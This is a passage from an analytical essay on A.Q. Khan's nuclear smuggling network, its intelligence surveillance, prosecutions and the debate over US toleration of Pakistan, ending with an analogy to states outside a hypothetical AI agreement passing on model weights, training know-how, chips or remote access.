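In late 1998 American intelligence also found evidence that Khan was trading enrichment technology to North Korea. The following January, Deputy Secretary of State Strobe Talbott asked Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif in Islamabad to stop the trade. Sharif replied that it covered only conventional arms. Talbott had not named Khan. Feroz Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier unrelated to him, later said the American warnings were too vague to act on. The vagueness protected American sources but gave Pakistani leaders an excuse to do nothing.

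### Inside the network

Libya's order made the network easier to spy on. Pakistan guarded Kahuta closely, but the work for Libya was spread across workshops on several continents, and the people running it had to telephone and e-mail each other. From about 2000 the CIA and Britain's MI6 recruited informants among Khan's associates, listened to his calls and traced the money, according to The New World's *The father of Iran’s nuclear programme*, co-written by a former chair of the US National Intelligence Council. Tenet later boasted, "We were inside his residence, inside his facilities, inside his rooms."

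The informants included Friedrich Tinner and his sons. StrategyPage's *Intelligence* (2008) states that they worked under CIA direction from 2001 and that the faulty parts they supplied caused Libya to give up its program. The second claim does not fit the inspectors' finding that nobody in Libya had assembled the P-2 parts.

German intelligence had its own source in Ernst Piffl, a businessman whom a court sentenced in 1998 to almost four years in prison for exporting centrifuge parts to Pakistan. At the end of his trial, Piffl let slip that he had been helping the German foreign intelligence service track Pakistan's purchases, but Khan kept ordering from his firm until 2001. The Germans learned from this correspondence that Henk Slebos, a Dutch friend of Khan's from university, would arrange the transport of one order. Authorities stopped the shipment and found ball bearings that matched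 the Urenco design Khan had stolen 25 years earlier.

The table compares what British and American intelligence had concluded with what Libya was receiving at the time.

| Date | What the agencies had concluded | What Libya received |
|---|---|---|
| April 2000 | Khan was linked to enrichment equipment for a Middle Eastern customer, probably Libya | It already had 20 P-1 centrifuges and parts for 200 more |
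| September 2000 | The network was mass-producing parts for large cascades | Two P-2 centrifuges and two small cylinders of uranium gas |
| 2001 | Tracking continued | A large cylinder of gas in February and a machine shop late in the year |
| March 2002 | Khan was running the business through Dubai, with a factory in Malaysia | Bomb documents, a few months earlier at most |
| July 2002 | The network was central to Libya's weapons program | More equipment was on order |
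| January 2003 | It would be dangerous to let Khan continue | P-2 parts had been arriving in quantity since December |

### The case for waiting

Einhorn said the United States could have stopped the network "as we knew it, at any time". Officials debated whether to do so at once or wait until they knew enough to destroy the whole network. The CIA and the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, argued for caution. If a government acted on an intercepted message, Khan's people might work out how it had been intercepted, and the agencies could lose a source that had cost millions of dollars.

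President George W. Bush's National Security Council staff heard about the network in January 2001. One of them, Richard Falkenrath, recalled a suspicion that the intelligence agencies only wanted to watch and report. But the staff were also unsure what Pakistan would tolerate. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda, and officials became even more reluctant to press it about Khan.

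American officials may have acted against Khan earlier. Dawn, citing The Washington Post, reported that Musharraf removed Khan from his laboratory in March 2001 after they convinced him that Khan was "leading a secret life". Musharraf has said that he got no American evidence of nuclear sales until the autumn of 2003. Both accounts could be true if the Americans described Khan's conduct without showing how they knew about it. Khan kept his business in Dubai after his removal.

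John Wolf, an assistant secretary of state at the time, called the operation "a textbook case of government doing things right." Perkovich disagreed, telling the Los Angeles Times, "I don't see what was gained by waiting."

By 2003 the agencies had identified the network's front companies, agents, finances and factories, and they had evidence specific enough to confront both Libya and Musharraf. The equipment that reached Libya in the meantime did little lasting harm, because it never enriched any uranium and inspectors later took control of it. Iran's known purchases had ended before 2000, though some deliveries to North Korea may have continued.

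The bomb documents were a more serious loss. Libya received them at least 18 months after the agencies had recognized the network and suspected that Libya was a customer. Wolf was not sure that either government knew about the documents before Libya decided to disarm, so even this close surveillance may have missed the most dangerous item in the sale. In the summer of 2002, network members realized they were being watched and began shredding papers and deleting e-mails. From then on, waiting gave them time to destroy the evidence the agencies hoped to collect. By that July the agencies also knew the main customer, the organizer and the factory, and it is hard to see what justified waiting another 15 months.

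The delay of the 1990s probably did more damage, because Iran made its larger purchase then. Most officials in those years did not think Khan was still selling to Iran, and the delay was not part of a plan to catch him.

### The BBC China

Libya began talking to the British before anyone seized a shipment. In March 2003, Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam approached an MI6 officer in London and offered to discuss Libya's weapons. Through the spring and summer, CIA and MI6 officers held occasional talks with the head of Libyan intelligence. Libya wanted an end to economic sanctions but kept importing centrifuge parts.

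In August, British intelligence received a tip that a shipment was about to leave the Malaysian factory. American satellites tracked it. In Dubai, the network repackaged the goods and loaded them onto the BBC China, a German-owned freighter. In October, the authorities had the ship diverted to an Italian port, where they unloaded five crates. The Arms Control Association describes the cargo as components for 1,000 centrifuges. The Malaysian police list includes 2,208 casings, which suggests that there were enough of some parts for more than that.

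American officials said the seizure finally persuaded Gaddafi to give up his weapons programs, though he probably had other reasons too. He had been trying to repair relations with the West since the late 1990s, largely to attract investment, and the invasion of Iraq in March 2003 may have hurried him. But the seizure came while Libya was still deciding how much to admit, and it gave American and British officials proof they could show the Libyans.

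Tenet (2004), in *Iraq and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, said the Libyans showed his officers their bomb design only after the officers convinced them that the CIA knew the program was for weapons. Tenet was defending the CIA against criticism of its work on Iraq, so he had an interest in presenting Libya as a success, but the inspectors' later findings largely support him on this point. Libya renounced its weapons on 19 December 2003, and the next month foreign teams began dismantling about 500 tons of equipment.

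### Khan's pardon and the questions he never had to answer

Secretary of State Colin Powell telephoned Musharraf and, by his own account, told him, "we are going public with this in a few weeks". Khan confessed and was pardoned in February 2004, then spent five years under house arrest. A Pakistani court ended the house arrest in February 2009, but guards still went with him whenever he left home, according to Firstpost's *‘Junta with nuclear weapons’* (2025). He died of Covid-19 in October 2021, and Pakistan gave him a state funeral.

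Pakistan refused to let the IAEA or the United States question Khan. As a compromise, the IAEA could send written questions to the Pakistani authorities, who sent back what they said were his answers. Breivik and Toft write that some questions reportedly went unanswered and that there was doubt about whether the other answers were complete or authentic. Pakistani officials said that direct interviews with a man who knew so much about their weapons would endanger national security. The concern was reasonable, but the refusal also protected any officers who had known about the sales. Pakistan questioned between 11 and 25 employees of the laboratory, held most of them for a few weeks, and had prosecuted none by early 2007.

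The United States had lifted its nonproliferation sanctions after September 2001, and it went ahead with a five-year, $3 billion package of economic and military assistance without making it conditional on access to Khan.

### What Bush told Putin in 2005

Bush presented the end of the network as a triumph. "We've uncovered their secrets," he said in a speech on 11 February 2004, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets*. Nineteen months later, he was still privately trying to find out what Khan had told his interrogators.

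The evidence is the transcript of Bush's meeting with the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, in the Oval Office on 16 September 2005. The National Security Archive (2025) sued for the release of this and other records of the two men's conversations, and obtained them in December 2025. In The White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (2005), the two are discussing Iran's laboratories when Putin says that cooperation with Pakistan "still exists". Bush answers that he has told Musharraf he is worried about transfers to Iran and North Korea, and keeps reminding him that the United States wants to know what Khan and his associates have said. "Either he's getting nothing or he's not being forthcoming," Bush adds.

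Putin then said that uranium of Pakistani origin had been found in Iran's centrifuges. Bush agreed, and called Iran's failure to tell the IAEA about it a violation. The agency's laboratory had finished testing the Pakistani components only the month before. Putin said the uranium's origin made him nervous, and Bush replied, "It makes us nervous, too."

Putin offered no evidence that Pakistan was still helping Iran, and Bush neither confirmed nor denied it, so the remark does not establish a new sale. The exchange is better evidence about American policy, because Bush suspected that Musharraf was withholding what Khan had said, but the only response he mentioned was to keep reminding Musharraf.

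### How the courts treated Khan's partners

By early 2007, about fifteen people in eight countries faced charges or had been tried. Sentences ranged from fines to just over seven years in prison. The table includes some later outcomes.

| Person | Role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| B.S.A. Tahir | Organized the business from Dubai | Malaysia held him without trial from 2004 and freed him in 2008 |
| Rainer Vollmerich | Shipped German goods to Pakistan through South Africa | Just over seven years in prison, 2005 |
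| Henk Slebos | Sent dual-use goods to Pakistan | Four months in prison and a large fine, 2005; he appealed |
| Gotthard Lerch | Helped supply equipment for Libya | Five and a half years in prison, 2008 |
| Gerhard Wisser | Arranged the South African work for Libya | Suspended sentence of 18 years after a guilty plea, 2007 |
| Johan Meyer | Built the equipment at Tradefin | Prosecutors dropped the charges, and he cooperated |
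| The Tinners | Supplied parts and ran production in Malaysia | Terms of 24 to 50 months in 2012, with no further time in prison |

Vollmerich received the longest sentence that was not suspended, for supplying Pakistan rather than its customers. Prosecutors usually had to rely on export laws, under which an offense might amount to a false statement about the final buyer. They also had trouble getting evidence from abroad. Germany asked Liechtenstein, Switzerland, Malaysia and South Africa for help in Lerch's case and had received no answer by early 2007. Procedural mistakes had already forced his trial to restart. Switzerland unsuccessfully asked the United States for information about the Tinners. American investigators shared little even with the IAEA, because they feared some of its member states would use the information to learn nuclear secrets.

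Breivik and Toft suspect that governments withheld evidence to protect their intelligence sources. The informants who had helped expose the network were now potential defendants, and a full trial could have revealed their work for the CIA.

### The Tinner files and the copies nobody can trace

In August 2007 the Federal Council, Switzerland's cabinet, refused to let prosecutors investigate whether the Tinners had illegally worked for a foreign state. That November it ordered the destruction of the files seized from them. Switzerland's president, Pascal Couchepin, revealed the destruction in May 2008 and said its purpose was to keep the weapon plans in the files away from terrorists and other states. The United States had wanted Switzerland to either hand over the files or destroy them.

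The parliamentary committee that oversees Swiss intelligence investigated and found that destroying the entire collection had been disproportionate. The danger Couchepin described was real for the weapon plans and centrifuge drawings, but it did not explain why the government also had to destroy ordinary business papers that prosecutors needed. Copies of some files later turned up in the federal prosecutor's archive, and the case survived in a much reduced form.

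Destroying one set of plans left any other copies intact. The IAEA reported in 2008 that members of the network held bomb-making documents that were more up to date than a related document found in Iran, evidently the paper on casting uranium hemispheres. Someone with access to later work must therefore have given the network newer papers than those it had offered in the 1980s. Albright wrote in 2008 that the Tinners' computers had also held designs for a smaller and more advanced weapon than the Chinese one Libya received.

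Inspectors could check the centrifuge parts in Libya against shipping papers and remove the parts, but they could not trace electronic files the same way, because someone who shares a file still has it. Because the network had destroyed many of its records and Pakistan would not let outsiders question Khan, investigators could not rule out an unidentified buyer.

### Pakistan's new controls and Resolution 1540

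Pakistan had begun to tighten control before the scandal. In 2000 it created the National Command Authority, a committee of civilian and military leaders, to direct its nuclear forces. The military runs the authority's secretariat, the Strategic Plans Division, which oversees the weapons laboratories, including Khan's. Khan nevertheless kept supplying Libya for three more years, partly because he was by then using foreign workshops. After 2004 the division tightened its screening of nuclear staff and expanded its own security force. Outside auditors and IAEA inspectors still cannot check the division's work at Kahuta.

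In September 2004 Pakistan's parliament passed an export control law that bans unlicensed exports of goods and technology related to nuclear weapons, with penalties of up to 14 years in prison. The law also applies to Pakistani citizens abroad, so it would cover a business like Khan's in Dubai. In 2007 Pakistan set up an office in its foreign ministry to administer the licenses. The exports that the old exemption from customs checks let through are now illegal without a license, but enforcement still depends heavily on the military establishment that failed to stop Khan.

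The United Nations tried to close similar gaps elsewhere. Resolution 1540, which the Security Council adopted unanimously on 28 April 2004, requires every state to prohibit private groups and individuals from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control exports, transit and financing. It binds states outside the NPT, including Pakistan, which voted for it as an elected member of the Council. Each government still has to write and enforce its own rules. The resolution targets people acting without lawful state authority, so it fits Pakistan's account of Khan better than the theory that the generals approved his sales.

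### Has Pakistan sold the technology again?

No comparable transfer of enrichment technology or weapon designs from Pakistan has become public since the network's exposure. In 2005, however, investigators in Europe reported that parts of the network seemed to be active again, this time buying for Pakistan. Authorities had intercepted several items, including high-strength aluminum for centrifuges. In 2009 the State Department said it believed the network was no longer operating, but warned that former members could resume the trade.

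More than two decades without a known sale is encouraging, especially since foreign agencies now know what to look for, but it does not prove that sales have stopped. American departments had reports that Khan was helping Iran, yet took about ten years to agree that he was. A file sent electronically would also be harder to detect than the crates that exposed the network in 2003.

In September 2025, Pakistan signed a defense pact with Saudi Arabia that raised a different concern. Pakistan's defense minister, Khawaja Asif, first suggested that Pakistan's nuclear capabilities would be available to Saudi Arabia under the pact, then said that nuclear weapons were not part of it. Even his first statement was closer to an offer of protection than to a sale, since Pakistan could keep the weapons and the technology.

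## Did toleration cause the spread?

Khan's customers bought technology from Pakistan's nuclear program, which the United States had chosen to tolerate. That toleration caused the spread only if pressure could have stopped the program, if the network could not have formed without it, and if the customers would otherwise have gone without centrifuges or waited longer for them. Analysts disagree most about how much the customers gained, and some think Khan's help slowed them down.

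### Could pressure have stopped Pakistan?

American pressure did stop another friendly government, South Korea's. In the mid-1970s, President Park Chung-hee was negotiating to buy a reprocessing plant from France as part of a secret weapons program. Gerald Ford's administration threatened to end American help with South Korea's civilian reactors and withdraw American troops, and Park's government canceled the purchase (Richard Cleary, in Sokolski, ed., *Moving Beyond Pretense*, 2014).

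South Korea's President Park had little choice, because he relied on American troops to deter North Korea, and the United States was his country's largest trading partner and held much of its debt. Pakistan did not depend on the United States in this way. After India's nuclear test in 1974, Pakistan asked the United States for a security guarantee, and Ford refused. He lifted an arms embargo in February 1975, but few weapons followed. In August 1976 his officials offered 100 A-7 combat aircraft if Pakistan would give up reprocessing. The threat to withhold the aircraft was weak, because Pakistan was already getting hardly any American arms.

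The United States never tried a generous offer either. In April 1977 Carter received a proposal for military aid, economic aid and a French reactor with financing, but he supported only the aircraft sale. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger had stated the American position in a July 1976 meeting: "Non-proliferation is not our only objective in South Asia."

In *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), Nicholas Miller, who wrote with Rabinowitz on American policy towards Pakistan, argues more generally that American sanctions work when the threat is credible and the target depends heavily on American trade, aid or troops. Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) largely accept this in their reviews of the book. In Pakistan's case, the two conditions did not coincide until it was too late. In 1979 the United States carried out its threat, but Pakistan had little aid to lose. By the mid-1980s Pakistan was receiving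 a great deal of aid and had learned that it could break its promises without losing any. When the United States cut off aid in 1990, Pakistan already had the means to make a bomb.

Miller also cautions against judging sanctions by their visible failures. Governments that fear sanctions tend not to start a weapons program, so the ones that get sanctioned are the most determined. Pakistan was determined after its defeat in 1971. Cleary calls the American effort half-hearted but concedes that a firmer one might have failed too. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who also contributed to Sokolski's collection, thinks pressure has worked mainly on states, such as South Korea and Taiwan, that needed a strong opponent of proliferation to protect them.

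One reviewer, Andrew Coe, doubts Miller's further claim that inducements work less well than sanctions. Sanctions make a weapons program less attractive and inducements make giving it up more attractive, so Coe expects both to work under similar conditions. A security guarantee and a large arms package might therefore have had some chance of persuading Pakistan to give up its program before 1978. But American officials were worried about plutonium at the time, so Pakistan might have accepted a deal on reprocessing and kept building centrifuges.

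Pressure alone would probably not have ended Pakistan's program, but it might have kept the program smaller. A smaller plant at Kahuta would have left Khan with fewer used centrifuges to sell.

### The sales set beside American policy

If American leniency had encouraged Khan directly, most of the trade should have happened in the years when aid was flowing. The table lists the known offers and deliveries alongside American policy at the time.

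| Date | Offer or delivery | American policy towards Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| January 1984 | Khan offers Libya centrifuge technology, and Libya declines | Large aid program under the 1981 waiver |
| 1987 | Iran buys P-1 drawings and sample parts | Aid continues; the waiver lapses in September and Congress renews it |
| Late 1990 | Offer to Iraq, which declines | Aid cut off that autumn |
| January 1991 | Libya receives some P-1 drawings and components | Aid cut off |
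| 1994–1996 | Iran receives parts for 500 P-1s, then P-2 drawings | Aid cut off |
| 1997–2000 | Libya receives 20 P-1s, parts for 200 more and two P-2s | Aid cut off, with further sanctions after the tests of May 1998 |
| About 1997–2001, perhaps until 2003 | North Korea receives about two dozen centrifuges, with training | Sanctions, which the United States lifts after September 2001 |
| Late 2001–2003 | Libya receives bomb documents, a machine shop and P-2 parts | Sanctions lifted and aid restored |

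Only two of the dealings in the table took place under the waiver, and little changed hands in either. Every complete centrifuge with a known delivery date arrived after 1990, and the United States was punishing Pakistan during most of the heavy selling. The simplest version of the charge against Washington, that it paid Pakistan and ignored Khan's sales, therefore fits the offers but not the large deliveries.

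The timing does not rule out toleration as a cause, however, because the used machines that Khan sold in the 1990s came from a plant that had grown during the waiver years. The harm took about ten years to appear. If toleration means living with a program instead of stopping it, toleration also continued after 1990, when the United States withdrew its aid but Kahuta kept running.

The American aid cut-off may help to explain the North Korean deal. General Beg had reportedly warned that Pakistan would share its technology if American support lapsed, and by 1996 the country was short of foreign currency. But the cut-off does not explain Khan's behavior in general, because he approached Libya while American aid was flowing, supplied it while Pakistan was under sanctions, and kept supplying it after the sanctions ended.

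### Would there have been a black market without Kahuta?

Khan had Urenco's drawings before American officials knew about the enrichment program they later tolerated. If pressure had closed Kahuta in 1979, he would still have had the drawings and his list of suppliers, and he would have needed another employer.

Without Pakistan's program, though, Khan would have been a metallurgist with stolen papers and no laboratory, and he would have had much less to sell. The program gave him designs that KRL had reworked, second-hand centrifuges that he could deliver at once, a working plant to show to North Korean visitors, and a Chinese bomb design.

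Khan's European suppliers might have gone into business without him. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) traces the centrifuge's recent spread from the Netherlands to Pakistan and from there to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Kemp has since come to think that such accounts exaggerate the importance of the black market. He also describes how experienced German engineers separately gave direct help to Iraq and South Africa. Khan had no part in that help, and Kemp thinks these are the only two countries where foreign help was sound enough, and came early enough, to bring forward the date of a useful centrifuge capability.

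Without Pakistan, Iran and Libya would probably still have found somebody to sell them centrifuge know-how. Libya had already hired a European expert, and German firms were supplying Iraq. Parts would still have been for sale, and some of the consultants for hire were better than Khan. But a buyer could not have ordered centrifuges that another country had already used, and Libya would have had to find a bomb design elsewhere.

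### How much was outside help worth?

*Proliferation Rings* (Braun and Chyba 2004), published soon after the revelations about Khan, distinguishes second-tier proliferation, in which developing countries trade nuclear and missile technology among themselves, from leaks out of established exporting countries. It calls the networks that conduct this trade "proliferation rings". Each member supplies what another lacks, as when North Korea provided missiles and Pakistan provided centrifuges, and the exchange makes a weapons program cheaper and faster. Braun and Chyba feared that the members would eventually make everything themselves and no longer need suppliers in countries that enforce export controls.

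Some of this has happened. North Korea apparently built Syria a complete nuclear reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007. But Khan's own network depended on the established exporters to the end, through Swiss, German and South African engineers. No ring of comparable size has come to light since.

In *Ringing in Proliferation*, Montgomery (2005) answered the pessimists, whom he called "proliferation determinists", by arguing that Iran, North Korea and Libya had not been able to shorten their development times significantly. They had drawings and parts but lacked tacit knowledge. The trade also resembled a star more than a ring, with suppliers such as Pakistan at the center and customers who learned little from one another. He therefore advised governments to concentrate on the suppliers, using benefits, credible threats and clear limits instead of trying to overthrow regimes.

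Montgomery's argument makes toleration harder to defend. If he is right, the customers gained little, but pressure on Pakistan would have done more to stop the trade than pressure anywhere else.

Montgomery's evidence on development times is also out of date. In 2005 Iran had tested one cascade and then shut it down, and no foreigner had seen a North Korean centrifuge plant. Two years later Iran was running nearly 3,000 centrifuges, and in 2010 North Korea showed Hecker a hall full of them. Montgomery has kept to his general view. In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, a later essay on 3-D printing, artificial intelligence and remote sensing, he argues that such technologies, like earlier advances, neither help nor hinder proliferation by themselves.

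Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, also questions the value of outside help, but because he thinks nearly every state can build basic centrifuges without it. Montgomery thought they were hard to build even with help. Kemp's chapter in Sokolski's book covers 20 countries that acquired centrifuges, 14 of which developed machines suitable for weapons work with no foreign assistance. The programs with known dates took an average of 25 months, give or take 11, to get a basic design ready for mass production. The early American and British teams needed about 15 months and never had more than 15 technical staff. Australia was the slowest, taking almost six years with at most six people.

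Iran compares badly with these programs. It had only three researchers on centrifuges until 1993, much like Australia at the start, but it also had Pakistan's drawings. It still took 12 years to put gas into a machine. Kemp argues that Khan sold his customers the wrong design. Urenco's centrifuge was far more complicated than the simple Soviet type with which most countries began, and the papers Khan brought from the Netherlands left out important manufacturing details. Kemp argues that Pakistan itself might have succeeded sooner if it had ignored Khan and continued its own work.

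Dealing with Khan also made a program easier to discover, because intelligence agencies were watching him. Kemp notes that the United States' knowledge of Libya's program was disproportionately about its purchases, and that it knew little about the work inside the country. By contrast, the Soviet Union opened its first large centrifuge plant in 1957, and the United States didn't learn of the Soviet plants until Russia disclosed them 34 years later.

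These findings seriously challenge the usual account of Khan's importance, but they do not prove that his help was worthless. Kemp's 20 countries all acquired centrifuges, so the sample provides little evidence of how often a country tries alone and fails. Libya, for example, failed to produce a working machine in a decade of work with a hired expert, but produced one in about three years with Khan's machines.

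Many of the countries that succeeded alone, including Britain, Japan and Sweden, were rich and industrialized. Kemp accepted part of this objection in an MIT News *3 Questions* interview, saying that states still had to know how to run a research and development program. He named Libya, and possibly Iraq, as countries held back by their own institutions.

A basic centrifuge also does less enrichment work than a P-2. Kemp estimates that producing 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium in a year would take about 5,000 simple Soviet-type machines, at roughly 1 SWU each. North Korea claimed in 2010 to have 2,000 centrifuges with a total capacity of 8,000 SWU, which would equal about 8,300 simple ones. A country that could have built the simple machine unaided would therefore still have gained from Khan's drawings and samples, if it could make the parts.

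An early study for the US Atomic Energy Commission, which suggested that foreign help mainly saves time, may have come closest to the truth. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* reports that the contractor, Union Carbide, found that even a relatively undeveloped country could secretly build a small centrifuge plant, but would need help from more experienced countries to do so quickly.

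### How many years did the customers save?

Any figure for the time saved is a guess about programs that never existed. But the dates of the real programs set some limits.

| Buyer | If outside help was worth little | If it was worth a great deal | Rough judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | A loss of up to eight years | A gain of about ten years | A gain of two to five years |
| North Korea | No gain | A gain of about ten years | A gain of two to six years |
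| Libya | No gain | At least seven years saved on a first working centrifuge | Several years saved on centrifuges, but no bomb material |

For Iran, the lower limit assumes that a team starting in 1985 would have matched Australia's six years. Iran would then have had a usable machine in 1991, eight years before it actually tested one with gas. The upper limit assumes that without Khan, Iran would have done as badly as Libya did in the 1980s. Neither seems likely. Iran was at war until 1988 and gave centrifuges little money or staff, so it would probably not have matched Australia. But its engineers were clearly better than Libya's, and their progress sped up soon after the second purchase.

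North Korea could probably have built some kind of centrifuge without help. Braun and Chyba write that it is thought to have built its reactors from published information on a 1950s British design, which took considerable skill. But the machines Hecker saw resembled the P-2, which is much harder to build, and North Korean engineers had reportedly seen Pakistan's plants operating. Pakistan took about a decade after Kahuta's first success to master its advanced models, so outside help could have saved North Korea about ten years at most.

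The time Libya saved made no difference once its government gave up the program. The effect of the bomb documents cannot be estimated in years, because Libya never used them and nobody knows who else has copies.

The sale to North Korea also did indirect harm. Iran Watch's *The Next North Korea?* recounts that the 1994 agreement with the United States unraveled in 2002 after the secret enrichment program came to light. Until then, the agreement had kept North Korea's plutonium out of use by keeping 8,000 spent fuel rods in storage. Braun and Chyba estimate that the rods contained enough plutonium for perhaps six bombs. The program's discovery helped end the agreement, but Khan is only partly responsible because the United States might have tried harder to save it.

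### Treaty members leaked too

Some of the technology also came from treaty members. The centrifuge design came from Urenco, whose three member governments all belonged to the treaty, and the German engineers who helped Iraq came from a treaty member. In 1975 West Germany openly agreed to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, which was then outside the treaty. Cleary writes that Ford and Kissinger avoided raising the sale in top-level talks because they did not want to damage relations with an important ally. The enrichment process West Germany supplied worked poorly, and Brazil later mastered enrichment through a secret program of its own.

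The United States had accidentally done as much as anyone to spread the basic centrifuge. Gernot Zippe, one of the German and Austrian scientists whom the Soviet Union had captured, helped develop the Soviet machine and returned home in 1956. Two years later the Atomic Energy Commission hired him to reproduce it in the United States, and by 1960 the government had released his reports to the public. Kemp finds that almost all the new centrifuge programs that followed, in countries including Israel, France, China, India and Brazil, used those reports. Most of the programs he calls "independent" therefore had outside help, even though nobody sold them anything.

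China's bomb design is the clearest case of technology passing from one state outside the treaty to another and then to a member, Libya. Joining the treaty thus did not stop states from leaking or buying technology, but it did give inspectors a right to ask questions in Iran and Libya that they never had in Pakistan.

India is not publicly known to have sold enrichment technology or bomb designs. It contributed to the spread of nuclear weapons mainly by example. After India's 1974 test, the head of Pakistan's atomic energy commission said that India had "opened the floodgate for nuclear weapons", and Pakistan sped up its own program.

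Israel's record is less clear because of its dealings with South Africa, which was also outside the treaty at the time. In the 1970s Israel reportedly supplied South Africa with tritium, a gas that can increase the power of a bomb, and received uranium ore concentrate in return. South Africa enriched the uranium for its bombs itself and used a simple design that did not need tritium, so this trade probably did little to help it build them.

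Leonard Weiss, a former Senate staff director, makes the more serious charge in Sokolski's collection that a 1979 flash over the South Atlantic was an Israeli nuclear test off South Africa, and that the US government did all it could to deny the possibility. If Weiss is right, Israel broke its secret 1969 understanding with the United States. As Miller and Scheinman describe it, the United States accepted the Israeli bomb, and Israel promised not to test or declare it. But even a joint test would not be a sale of the means to make bomb material. South Africa later dismantled its weapons, so whatever it received from Israel did not leave behind another nuclear-armed state.

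Israel's example may have done more harm. Cleary writes that Park and his advisers hoped the United States would come to accept a South Korean bomb as it had accepted Israel's. In the 1960s, President John F. Kennedy had already worried that Israel's reactor might lead Egypt to ask the Soviet Union for help with nuclear weapons.

Of the three tolerated holdouts, only Pakistan is known to have sold enrichment technology. Toleration therefore does not always lead to sales, but three cases are far too few to estimate how likely a holdout is to sell. Pakistan's program was built around foreign suppliers who stood to gain from exports, and nobody audited the accounts of the man who ran it. There is no sign of the same combination in India or Israel.

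### What toleration bought, and what force might have cost

The main benefit of toleration was Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. Pakistan had its own reasons to oppose a Soviet army on its border, so some of that help would have continued without American leniency, though it is hard to say how much. Zia turned down Carter's first offer, of about $400 million in aid, as too small, which suggests he thought the Americans needed him at least as much as he needed them. But the CIA expected his help to decline if aid stopped.

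Even viewed generously, the Afghan war justifies toleration only from 1980 to early 1989. The United States had other reasons for its weak offers of 1976 and 1977, and the war was over before the large deliveries began. The war also justifies leniency about Kahuta more easily than neglect of exports. Pakistan's leaders regarded the bomb as essential to national survival but had no comparable stake in arming Libya. They might have resented questions about Khan's exports, but they had much less reason to end cooperation over such questions.

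Stopping the program might eventually have required the United States to use force, and the record of earlier attacks is discouraging. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Kemp writes that this seems to have strengthened Iraq's ambitions and pushed it towards centrifuges, which foreign intelligence agencies then missed. The attack on Syria's reactor in 2007 worked better because Syria had depended on North Korea and could not rebuild by itself.

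Pakistan in the early 1980s was more like Iraq than Syria. Its engineers understood their centrifuges and knew where to buy parts, so bombing Kahuta would probably have delayed the program without ending it. Bombing can also leave inspectors unable to say where enriched uranium is, as happened when the attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 wrecked the known plants. An attack on Pakistan would also have closed the supply route to Afghanistan and might have made Pakistani generals more willing to help other enemies of the United States.

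Sanctions carried less risk, but those of the 1990s ended neither the weapons program nor the exports, and the United States lost much of its contact with Pakistani officials as a result. Sanctions might have done more in 1979 or 1987, before Pakistan had a bomb, but the failure of the first cut-off of aid is a reason to doubt it.

### Two verdicts

The claim that the tolerated holdouts did no harm is almost certainly false. Kemp's findings make the case against it weaker than a list of the sales would suggest, because a buyer can acquire equipment without getting a bomb any sooner. But the claim is true only if Iran and North Korea both gained nothing from their purchases and the bomb design went no further than Libya, and North Korea's machines alone make that hard to believe. It is much less certain that refusing to tolerate Pakistan's program would have prevented the harm, since Pakistan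 might have defied the pressure and other sellers were available.

The weaker claim, that the treaty survived and the harm was acceptable, holds up better, because tolerating Pakistan did not start a general rush for nuclear weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann, another reviewer writing with Saunders and colleagues, takes Miller's book to imply that without American policy there would be far more than nine nuclear powers today. Coe adds that each new arsenal must have had only a modest effect on other states if the United States could still hold most of them back after several had acquired the bomb.

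The American decision to tolerate the Kahuta plant after 1984 is defensible, because the alternatives were sanctions that would probably have failed or a war that might have been worse than Khan's sales. The failure to watch Pakistan's exports is much harder to defend, because American officials had foreseen the danger in 1979 and watching for it would have taken little effort compared with trying to close the plant. South Korea had no say in either decision and is now within range of North Korea's weapons, so its government may well judge the harm to be greater than Washington does.

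## What a state outside an AI agreement could pass on

No binding international agreement limits how capable an AI model may be or who may train one, so no state can be a holdout yet. Researchers have studied the nuclear precedent in case governments agree on limits, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it for AI. If an agreement restricted the most capable models, a holdout would be a state that had not joined and could train such models or host them in data centers on its territory.

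An AI holdout could pass on the weights of a trained model, the know-how to train one, the chips, or paid remote access to a model that stays on the holdout's computers. The table pairs each with the nearest thing Khan's network sold.

| Good | What the recipient still needs | How visible the transfer is | Can anyone undo it? | Nearest item in Khan's trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Enough chips to run the model | Hardly at all | No | A complete centrifuge |
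| Training know-how | Many chips, data, money and time | Hardly at all | No | Drawings, manuals and training |
| Chips | A model or the skill to train one, plus power and staff | Fairly, since they travel as freight | Partly, by seizure | Centrifuge parts and machines |
| Paid remote access | Money and a connection | The seller can see every request; outsiders see little | The seller can end it, but the customer keeps the answers | Help with running a plant |

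### Model weights

Developers often need thousands of specialized chips to train a leading model, but a recipient who has the finished weights can skip the training. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares training to enrichment, with chips as the centrifuges and data centers as the enrichment plants. On that comparison, the weights correspond to the enriched uranium, and Khan is not known to have sold any bomb material. The closest thing he sold was a complete centrifuge, which also saved the buyer from making something difficult. But Libya could not turn one centrifuge into a thousand, while anyone who has the weights can copy them at almost no cost.

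Sastry and colleagues see no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of model weights. Information about bomb design is often not enough to produce a bomb, because the builder still needs uranium. A person with the weights and moderate skill in machine learning already has the part that was expensive to produce.

Copying is also fast. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, as engineers call the individual weights, and each takes up one byte:

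10¹² parameters × 1 byte = 1 terabyte = 8 × 10¹² bits

A link that carries 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed for a data center, would then need

8 × 10¹² bits / 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds

or about 13 minutes. A home connection of 100 megabits per second would need about 22 hours, and the file would also fit on a portable drive. Libya received its first complete centrifuges in 1997 and its last container of parts in March 2004, and after those seven years it still had no rotors for its main order.

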